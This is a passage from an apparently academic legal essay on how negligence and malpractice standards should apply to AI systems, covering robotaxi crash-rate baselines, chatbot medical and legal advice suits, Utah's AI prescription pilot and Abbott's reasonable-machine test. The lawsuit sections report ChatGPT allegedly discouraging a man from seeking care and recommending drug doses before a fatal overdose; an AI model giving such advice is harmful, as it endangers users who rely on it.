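The most developed proposal comes from Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa. In *Reasonable AI* (2025), he argues that strict regulation and strict corporate liability would slow innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage abroad. He would keep negligence but change what AI is compared with. He argues that comparing AI only with people sets the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI systems often doesn't work, because there are too few of them to form a baseline. Under his test, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than human and AI actors, taken together, do when they engage in the same type of conduct.

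Liability depends on the whole system's accident rate, not on the particular crash. In a 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis said that a company would be liable for the accidents its cars caused if they had more accidents than the baseline, but not if they had fewer. He confirmed that a company with fewer accidents would not be liable even if one of its cars malfunctioned and killed someone. He expected that states would probably adopt the standard through legislation, since they collect much of the data.

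Diamantis claims the standard has three advantages: it provides a baseline even when hardly any comparable algorithms exist, it gives firms a reason to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those, and it becomes more demanding as AI improves and spreads. Dickinson (2026), who thinks existing law can handle most AI harms, adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that the approach is a middle ground between strict liability and ordinary negligence, and that it spares courts from having to examine how an inscrutable system works.

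Suppose people drive 95 million miles at 4 crashes per million, and AI drives 5 million at 3. That makes 380 + 15 = 395 crashes in 100 million miles, a combined rate of 3.95 per million, and the AI passes because its rate is lower. Nearly all of the baseline comes from the human record, so it doesn't matter that there is little other AI to compare with. Later, AI drives 80 million miles at 1 crash per million, and people drive 20 million, still at 4. That makes 80 + 80 = 160 crashes, a combined rate of 1.6. A new AI system with a rate of 2 fails, although it has half the human crash rate.

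Whether the newcomer should fail depends on whose miles it takes over. Over 10 million miles it would have 20 crashes, which is 20 fewer than people would have and 10 more than the established AI would have. The combined rate gives the right answer when the newcomer takes miles from people and AI in proportion to how much each now drives. But a company that wanted to serve country towns where no other robotaxi operates would be replacing only human drivers. It would halve the number of crashes there and still be liable for all that remained. So the claim that firms would release all the algorithms that make us safer is too strong.

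It is also somewhat unclear whether to compare how often injuries occur or how much harm results. Diamantis's abstract refers to how often a system causes injury, while the test in a passage that Dickinson quotes is whether it causes less harm than the "weighted average" for all actors. A system that crashed half as often as average, but did three times as much harm per crash, would pass a test of frequency and fail a test of total harm.

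### When one firm does most of the driving

It might seem that a very large firm could hide inside an average that it mostly makes up itself. The algebra shows that the problem is slightly different. Let s be the firm's share of the miles, r its crash rate, and q the rate of everyone else taken together. The combined rate c is

c = s × r + (1 − s) × q.

Subtracting this from r gives

r − c = (1 − s) × (r − q).

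If anyone else drives, 1 − s is positive, so r is above c exactly when r is above q. Including the firm's own miles never changes the result, so the standard in effect compares each firm with everyone else.

This standard favors a firm with most of the market. Suppose one company drives all 80 million AI miles in the example, at 1 crash per million, and everyone else is a human driver, at 4. The company's rate could rise to 3.9, and its crashes from 80 to 312, without making it negligent, because the combined rate would rise to 3.92. While the company's rate is still 1, the combined rate is 1.6, so a newcomer would be negligent above 1.6, but the company would be negligent only if its own rate rose above 4. That limit falls over time only if its rivals improve. A firm that drove every mile could never be negligent, since its rate would be the combined rate.

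The combined rate also makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the company's rate were 5, it would be 25% worse than everyone else's but only about 4% worse than the combined rate of 4.8, a difference an expert witness could easily describe as noise. A court would do better to compare the company directly with the others. A legislature could also compare a firm with its own past record, though that would penalise firms for having done well in the past.

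### What an average can hide

Engineers call a requirement of this kind a positive risk balance. The idea comes from an ethics commission that told Germany's transport ministry in 2017 that licensing automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry has since used this as its main guide to acceptable safety. Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge machines against machines also requires that the machine first be safer than people on average. Koopman and Widen think a positive risk balance is necessary but far from sufficient.

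A fair baseline is hard to find. A company might compare a new robotaxi's harm rate on dry city streets with a national average that includes snow, drunk drivers and twelve-year-old cars. Road type alone can make a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike.

Even when the comparison matches roads and weather, a company can credit its self-driving software with safety gains that come from the car's other equipment. Suppose the average car has 4 crashes per million miles. A newer model with automatic emergency braking has 3 when a person drives it and 3.6 when its self-driving software does. The company can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than average, although the car crashes 20% more often when the software drives than when a person does. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. *Operationalization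 of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) avoids it by defining a positive risk balance as a comparison between the automated car and a state-of-the-art car that a human drives.

A good average can also excuse a reckless act. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The example is somewhat realistic, since Tesla had to recall cars in 2022 because their software did not always bring them to a complete stop. In ordinary negligence, a good record is no defence, but under the combined rate the victims' families would recover nothing.

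Diamantis can reply that the fleet has spared many more families, but it could have spared these too by stopping at stop signs, which would have made some journeys slightly longer. The Hand formula would require that precaution because the delay is so small compared with the deaths prevented. The combined rate requires nothing more of a firm already below the line. Insurance could pay the families, as Dickinson suggests for people hurt by AI when nobody was at fault, but it would not by itself give the company a reason to change the software. This seems to me the main weakness of the standard.

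An average harm rate also doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall, who observed that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Risk can shift this way without anyone intending it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), recent planning software minimises risk as seen from the automated car, which can increase the risk to other people on the road. When the researchers had the car balance everyone's risk instead, overall risk fell the most, though the car's own risk was slightly higher. A company that sells rides has a commercial reason to protect its passengers over other people on the road.

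One remedy is to set limits for particular conditions and groups as well as for the average. Families for Safe Streets is an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in crashes. Its 2026 framework, *Safety First, Always*, proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule" that would require automated vehicles, before full commercial deployment, to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse than them in any single operating environment, such as a particular area or kind of weather. The group thinks matching human drivers is far too low a bar, and in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) it compares this to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. To limit the harm from waiting, the framework would allow supervised pilots at lower thresholds, such as two or four times safer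 than people. Changing Lanes explains that it would also require equally good detection across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices, because a safe neighbourhood can still contain people whom the cars fail to detect.

Koopman and Widen would require more of automated vehicles than a positive risk balance. The vehicles would also have to avoid shifting risk, on balance, onto vulnerable groups, rarely drive negligently, drive defensively and competently, and meet the industry's own safety standards. No particular behaviour could pose an unreasonable risk, whatever the total risk. Koopman and Widen also want companies to address ethics and equity, which includes being transparent and not making a human take the blame for failures they had little control over.

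Koopman and Widen include defensive driving because a company could otherwise leave out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. If robotaxis brake for no visible reason and other cars hit them twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, the drivers behind may be blamed every time, but the robotaxis still contribute to the crashes. Koopman and Widen would therefore count total crashes as well as those the computer driver caused.

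The list is about whether a vehicle is safe enough to be on the road, not who should pay after a crash. An average is more useful for the first question because a regulator has to decide about a whole fleet, while a court has to decide one injured person's case.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are so rare that a rate can take years to establish. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through n miles is R to the power n. To show with confidence C that the fleet is no more deadly than the benchmark, it must drive

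n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. NHTSA puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 0.999999989. At 95% confidence, n is about 272 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without killing anyone. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 431 million miles. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by July 2026, according to Changing Lanes.

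Showing that a fleet is only slightly better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) notes that RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. The safer the cars become, the longer it takes to record enough deaths to measure the rate.

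The outcome of a lawsuit would depend largely on who has to prove the rate. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles without killing anyone, then kills the claimant's husband. Its earlier record was weak evidence of safety, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had an 80% chance of the same record. One death in 20 million miles is more than four times the human rate, but it may be bad luck. The claimant would therefore probably lose if she had to prove that the fleet is worse than average, and the company would probably lose if it had to prove that the fleet is better.

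The usual reply is to count harms that are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. But a low injury rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the two are related as they are for human drivers. Koopman and Widen point out that one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before anyone withdrew it. Updates also make it unclear whether miles driven with an older version still count.

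Better statistics can help a little. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises the earlier estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a safety engineering mailing list, argues that RAND's question was unrealistic because nobody starts from complete ignorance about a car. Its developers should have grounds for confidence before it goes on the road, and the miles it drives add to that confidence. This is sensible engineering, but it loses some of the simplicity that made rates attractive, because a court would also have to assess the earlier evidence.

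Protecting particular groups or places makes the shortage of data worse. If a fleet had to be proven safe separately in ten areas, it would need 272 million miles without a death in each. Andrew Miller, who contributed to the Families for Safe Streets framework and writes Changing Lanes, would therefore judge each area by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving that hurts nobody. Including unlawful driving makes this a test of conduct as well as harm rates.

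### Tasks without a denominator

We can measure driving harms per mile. Some other tasks also have natural units, such as X-rays read or loan applications decided, but most of what people do with chatbots does not.

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 2 injuries per million answers about health, and a telephone line staffed by nurses contributes to 3 per million calls. The chatbot looks safer by that measure, but if a typical conversation contains five answers, its rate is 10 per million conversations, and it looks more than three times as dangerous as the telephone line. Neither unit is obviously wrong. It's also unclear whether nurses are the right comparison, since many users would otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web or done nothing, and nobody records how often those alternatives lead to harm.

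The injuries are also hard to count. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, whereas a person who stays at home on a chatbot's advice may die without anyone connecting the death to the advice. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that no system yet tracks AI harms, so any reported count is a minimum. It cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits, which found that roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. That figure is a rate, but it measures how many recommendations could do harm rather than how many people were harmed.

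A developer could hire doctors to grade a random sample of its model's answers alongside answers from nurses. This would compare error rates fairly, though not injuries, and somebody would still have to decide which conversations to sample from. In a case like Scott Winters's, OpenAI would prefer to count every conversation about health, most of which are harmless, while Winters would want to count only those where someone described symptoms like his. Diamantis's phrase "the same type of conduct" does not settle which of them is right.

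## The professional standard: judging AI as an expert

When a patient sues a doctor, the court usually asks other doctors whether the treatment was acceptable, because nobody keeps a reliable count of the harm that bad diagnoses or bad legal advice cause. A court could apply this professional standard to an AI system that does a doctor's work, to the engineers who built it, or to a doctor who relies on its advice. It could apply the standard to one without applying it to the others, so a hospital's scan-reading software might have to perform as well as a competent radiologist even if its engineers are ordinary employees who owe ordinary care.

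### How malpractice law works

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and the traditional rule lets a jury ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes several related rules. The jury must hear from expert witnesses unless the mistake is obvious to anyone, such as operating on the wrong leg. Many American states require a member of the profession to certify in writing that a claim has merit before a court will hear it. Professionals also cannot escape liability by having clients sign a waiver. A profession may require more of its members than a jury would on some points and less on others, so the professional standard is not simply higher or lower than ordinary care.

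The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

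The House of Lords limited this deference in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The doctor said she would not have put a tube down his throat even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected this to be rare, and the claim failed.

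Washington State's Supreme Court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had not measured the pressure in her eyes until she was 32, because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Only about 1 in 25,000 people that age has the disease. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, and one objection to its reasoning is that doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one with glaucoma.

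Deference to professional custom has also weakened in less dramatic ways. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, which defines reasonable care by the skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. Custom remains important evidence, but a jury can find that a common practice was not competent. The restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it.

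Suppose a new AI tool catches cancers that most radiologists miss. Under the traditional rule, a radiologist who ignores the tool is safe from liability until enough of her colleagues use it. The restatement would let a patient argue earlier that competent doctors already know it works.

### When a chatbot does expert work

One argument for holding AI to the expert's standard is that a patient needs the same answer about a blood clot whoever gives it. Courts already apply this reasoning to people without qualifications. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after an unlicensed chiropractor treated her. New York's highest court held that anyone who offers to treat the sick must show the skill of a qualified practitioner. But it also held that the chiropractor's lack of a licence did not itself prove he had treated her carelessly.

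The same distinction matters in Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* lists eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. One of his lawyers argues that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. His lawyers want the courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. They also want OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. If the court followed *Brown*, showing that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence would not be enough to prove negligence. Winters, who says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, would need doctors to testify that a competent colleague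 would have recognised them from what he typed.

A family made similar claims in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, filed in May 2026 over a fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine by recommending doses, and also pleads negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The family also relies on a California law against AI that appears to give advice from a licensed professional. According to the complaint, such personal advice went against the safety metrics OpenAI uses to assess its own models. That argument could help the family even if the court refuses to compare ChatGPT with a doctor, because it is based on OpenAI's own idea of safety.

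The professional standard fits less well when the person suing never asked for the advice. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois for interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, as the National Law Review reports. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability benefits claim with the company and later used ChatGPT to try to undo the settlement. She then filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Lawyers generally owe their duty of care to clients and not to the other side, so if ChatGPT's arguments were as bad as Nippon Life alleges, Dela Torre would be the one with the natural malpractice claim.

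English law offers some support for OpenAI's reply that it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. In *Phillips v William Whiteley Ltd* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The court expected the jeweller to be as careful as a competent jeweller, not a surgeon, because a customer who wants a surgeon's care can go to a surgeon. A general chatbot might likewise owe only the care of a well-read acquaintance.

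But the jeweller did only what jewellers usually do. A chatbot that displays a notice saying it is not a doctor, then tells a man which illness explains his symptoms and that he need not go to hospital, has acted as a doctor despite the notice. The better test is what the system did and whether a sensible user would have relied on it. A disclaimer is even weaker when the company sells a specialised health product. The rule against malpractice waivers also supports discounting the disclaimer, but only once a court has decided that the chatbot gave professional advice.

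A physician's standard is less severe than it sounds, because it requires only what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. Critics may worry that it would drive chatbots out of medicine and hurt people who cannot afford a doctor. But a physician who had only a typed description of chest pain would often tell the patient to see someone who could examine him, and so would a sensible friend. Winters might therefore get the same result under the ordinary standard, whereas the choice of standard could decide the outcome in a case like *Turner-Scott*, where it takes training to know which combination of drugs is dangerous.

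Deference to schools of thought would need some adjustment for AI. A doctor who belongs to a minority school usually treats all her patients by its methods, and they can know this when they choose her. A model trained on the whole medical literature can produce whichever minority view the user hopes to hear. Its developer should not be able to defend each answer by finding a respectable school afterwards that supports it.

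Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a New York bill, S7263, would stop chatbots from giving substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. People who suffered harm could sue the firm that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licensed the technology to that firm. Telling users that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. The bill seems to penalise giving the advice even if a competent professional would have given the same advice, so it is closer to a licensing rule than to a standard of care. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A user who asks how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice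 wants information, but if she pastes in her own notice and asks what to do, the answer starts to look like a lawyer's. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill has been in the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June 2026.

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first state to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The system comes from Doctronic, and patients pay $4 per renewal. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which reviewers sample about 10% at random. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical outputs, according to the Center for Data Innovation. On 20 April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend such systems while it reviewed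 their safety and legality, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported the board. In October the state instead authorised AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must review every case.

Utah's AI office then published a draft law on 24 November for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), whoever controls a clinical AI system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue that person or firm for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Checking only a sample of outputs,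 as in Doctronic's pilot, which sampled 10%, would not count as review. A clinician's check would also not count if she had too many outputs, or too little time, to judge each one.

The draft gives courts a rule that the common law has so far lacked, under which a firm must pay when its AI falls short of a human standard. The comparison with a doctor is also easier here than with a general chatbot, because renewing a prescription is a defined task that doctors do every day. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would license AI as a new type of health care provider, with cover equivalent to malpractice insurance. Nonalgorithmic also reports that Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft federal bill under which Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own.

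### Are AI engineers a profession?

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi asks whether courts should treat the people who train AI models as they treat doctors, by deferring to the customs of their profession. In his account, courts defer because juries are too quick to blame a surgeon whose patient dies, although some patients will die however well surgeons operate. He does not think the deference is a reward for prestige, since medicine and law had little of it when courts developed the rule. An occupation should get this treatment if its science is so uncertain that practitioners must use personal judgment, if some bad outcomes are therefore inevitable, and if society needs the service anyway. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not decide whether an occupation qualifies.

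Some bad outcomes are inevitable in AI because a model only approximates the world. Some tasks require more judgment than others, and engineers have the least to guide them when they set up training. They choose the structure of the network and its hyperparameters, which are settings that control, for example, how much the model changes after each batch of examples. No theory predicts which values will work best, and trying them all would be impractical, so engineers rely on trial and error and on what worked before. Even so, most of them choose from a fairly narrow range.

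Preparing the data also takes some judgment, such as deciding which labels to attach to a set of images and how to fill gaps when there are too few examples. But much of this work is routine, and firms often outsource it or reuse data that others have prepared. Choi expects standard labelling schemes and certified datasets to remove more of the guesswork. Experts are less likely to agree about whether to use some data at all, such as police records that reflect past discrimination. That dispute is largely about justice, so there seems to be little reason for engineers' customs to settle it.

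Testing is the most orderly part of developing a model. An engineer can hold back between a fifth and a half of the data, run the finished model on it and count the errors. Ordinary software can fail at any point in its code, so passing one test reveals little about whether it will pass the next. Because a neural network is a smooth mathematical function, a sample of its behaviour reveals more about the rest. Choi therefore thinks tests could give courts objective evidence of how careful a developer was. But tests have limits that are serious for a chatbot. Choi concedes that models often do worse in use than in tests, that small malicious changes to an input can produce strange results, and that newly written text is much harder to grade than a label.

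He proposes different rules for different periods and kinds of work. For the near term he favours strict liability, because society does not yet depend on AI. He compares AI with early aviation. Everyone could see the benefits of flying, but in 1938 the American Law Institute still classed it as ultrahazardous because aeroplanes were hard to control, could do great harm and were not yet a common or essential way to travel. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he thinks courts should apply the malpractice standard to work on which experts cannot agree, and ordinary reasonable care wherever they can agree on a baseline. On his description, hyperparameters would probably fall under malpractice for some time, while basic testing would be an early candidate for ordinary care.

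The argument for starting with strict liability has dated quickly. When Choi wrote, deep learning was only beginning to come into common use, and two years later software was renewing prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic's service is convenient but not essential, since patients could go back to their doctors if the company closed. But under this argument, developers would earn a gentler rule by making the public depend on them, so a company that expected the change would have a reason to spread its product quickly, before anyone understood the risks.

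A more obvious objection to the malpractice standard is that a young industry would set its own standard. Suppose five companies train all the largest models, and three skip an expensive safety test. Skipping it is then the majority practice, and a victim could not use the other two companies' testing to prove negligence. Even if only one company skipped the test, its lawyers might argue that it followed a minority school of thought. Most people qualified to testify about industry custom would have worked for one of the five companies or might hope to.

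Choi gives a partial answer in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, where he is more favourable to the customary standard. Experts would have to describe the industry's practices in open court, which would at least make them public. Courts could also condemn obviously unacceptable practices without expert evidence. He suggests compiling lists of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Courts could add the *Bolitho* limit and refuse to defer to a custom unless someone had weighed the risks of skipping the test.

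These safeguards would only partly answer the objection. Doctors can lose their licences for putting a patient at risk, whereas AI engineers take instructions from companies that are competing to release products. Choi is right that licensing does not define a profession, but licensing gives courts some reason to think that medical customs developed with patients in mind. The objection matters most for decisions about testing and release, and much less for technical choices such as learning rates, on which hardly anyone outside the field has an opinion and few victims would base a lawsuit. Choi's scheme withstands the objection fairly well if courts defer only on such technical choices and apply ordinary care to the decision to release a model.

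### Doctors who rely on AI

When AI only gives advice, a doctor still makes the decision, and an injured patient can sue her. She may have done nothing wrong. Selbst argues that she often cannot tell the system's mistakes from its insights. Her attention is also limited, so she cannot assess every case afresh after seeing the system's recommendation. Selbst adds that AI can introduce security flaws into decisions that did not previously depend on software, and that its errors may harm some groups of patients more than others. A doctor can do little about a hacked system or skewed training data while she is treating someone. Requiring her to override the system whenever she disagreed would remove most of the benefit of using it, but her review would be pointless if she never overrode it.

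Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law, because it favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of American adults, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

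In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

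| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Tobia and colleagues: US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues: US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

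A doctor who rejects the non-standard advice gives the standard dose, and one who rejects the standard advice gives the high dose, so the effect of following the AI can be separated from the effect of following custom. In the 2020 study, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 whether the doctor had followed the AI or overruled it. Potential jurors thus gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as the profession's custom. In the later American sample, following the AI still had the larger effect, but the two effects were only 0.42 and 0.29. A doctor who relied on the older figures would therefore have overestimated how much the AI's agreement protects her.

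The German physicians rated every decision higher than either group of laypeople did, which may reflect sympathy with a colleague. They also saw no real difference between accepting standard and non-standard advice. This is slightly worrying for patients, since physicians like these would tell a German court what competent practice is.

Hindsight may explain some of the preference for following the AI. Every patient in the story was harmed, so the AI seemed to have been right whenever the doctor had rejected its advice. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, and they rated how reasonable a decision was without giving a verdict. Neither study included a doctor who had no AI, so neither can show whether a hospital increases its doctors' legal risk by installing AI.

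Two American studies of radiologists, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, come closer to that question. In a 2025 study from Brown University, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. If an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist missed it anyway, 72.9% did. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share fell to 48.8%. This last reaction is hard to defend, because an even chance of a bleed in the brain should make a radiologist look harder. In the other study, published in March 2026, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before. A hospital could reduce its doctors' risk by having them read each scan twice, but this would use up some of the time the AI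 was meant to save.

Utah's draft law would leave less of this to jurors' instincts. According to Nonalgorithmic, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on a wrong output, and nothing the system displayed gave her a fair chance to spot the mistake, a court would start from the presumption that she had taken proper care. The patient could rebut this by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught it. The presumption would not protect the developer, or a hospital that had chosen, configured or monitored the system badly. This largely answers Selbst's worry about patients who have nobody to sue, because they could still bring claims against the firms that had a better chance than the doctor of finding the error.

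What a clinician can reasonably detect depends partly on what she knows about the tool. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how developers built their predictive tools and how well the tools perform. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before using a tool.

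## The reasonable machine: judging AI against other AI

A court could apply a reasonable-machine standard, judging an AI system by what other AI systems would have done. If a hospital's software can find tumours that most radiologists miss, comparing it with a competent radiologist would excuse it for overlooking tumours it should have found. A human standard would also excuse a car that detects a pedestrian in the dark but fails to brake, because a careful human driver would never have seen him. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, is the best-known supporter of the reasonable-machine standard, although he would apply it only after machines have proved safer than people.

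### Three crane accidents

Under American law, someone injured by a worker usually has to prove negligence, but if a defective machine doing the same job causes the same injury, its supplier is strictly liable. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) says he thinks this discourages firms from replacing people with safer machines. He uses three imaginary accidents to argue that the law misplaces the boundary between negligence and strict liability.

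Abbott compares three crane accidents. In the first, the operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, the operator does nothing wrong, but the crane tips over and lands on someone. In the third, a computer runs the crane with nobody aboard and makes the same mistake as the first operator, with the same result. Courts ask whether the first operator took reasonable care, but treat the crane in the second accident and the computer in the third as defective products. Abbott objects that the computer was doing the operator's job when it made the mistake, whereas the crane that tipped over was only a tool. He would apply negligence law to the computer's mistake, as courts do to the operator's.

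This treatment would cover any machine doing a task that a person could reasonably do. Software that drives a taxi would qualify, but the taxi's engine would not, because no person could do the engine's work. A new taxi company could qualify even if it had never employed a driver, because people could have done the driving. It would not matter whether the software follows rules that a programmer wrote or learned its behaviour from data, since a person it hits suffers the same injury either way.

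### Earning the negligence standard

A supplier would get this treatment only after proving, on the balance of probabilities, that its system is safer on average than a person. Until then, it would remain strictly liable. Once it had qualified, a court would ask whether the computer's act fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and if so, the manufacturer and other firms in the supply chain would pay. Koopman and Widen apply much the same test to their computer driver, except that Abbott makes the supplier qualify for it. If a qualified taxi company's car ran a red light and hit a cyclist, the company would still have to pay the cyclist. *Reasonable Robots* (2020), a chapter of Abbott's book *The Reasonable Robot*, adds that courts would find an act simpler to judge than a design.

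A supplier could also lose the negligence standard. Abbott imagines that Tesla predicts one death for every 200 million miles its cars drive themselves, but plaintiffs show that the cars actually cause one every 50 million. Strict liability would then apply again. He considers letting Tesla keep the negligence standard if it had believed its prediction in good faith and monitored its cars, but rejects this because companies might not look hard for evidence that their cars were less safe than predicted.

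To qualify, the cars only have to be safer than people, even if they are less safe than Tesla predicted. Abbott's round figure for a human driver is one death per 100 million miles, so a car that caused one per 150 million would fall short of the prediction but still qualify. Four deaths in the first 200 million miles would be strong evidence against the prediction, because a fleet as safe as Tesla had predicted would have only about a 2% chance of four or more. They would be weaker evidence that the fleet is worse than people, since a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 14% chance of four or more. But Tesla has to prove that its cars are safer, and it would struggle to do so with that record.

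The supplier has to prove only that its system is safer overall, even if the system is bad at the task that caused the accident. Abbott imagines cars that are better than people at avoiding other vehicles in general but worse at avoiding white ones. The owner of a white car hit by one of them would still have to prove negligence. The same would apply to a crash in the rain, if the car was ten times safer than a person on average but only half as safe in wet weather, and to diagnostic software that beats physicians overall but is poor at finding lung cancer. The supplier would often lose such cases anyway, because a careful driver would have avoided the white car and a competent physician would have found the cancer. Abbott's rule is therefore better for these victims than Diamantis's combined rate, under which a good average defeats the claim.

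Abbott concedes that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve their products, but argues that replacing human drivers with computers saves more lives than making the computers safer. Suppose a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles, and the person causes one death per 100 million miles while the computer causes one per billion. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the person with a second computer would reduce it to 20. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Conklin 2020), a mostly favourable review of Abbott's book, accepts the argument.

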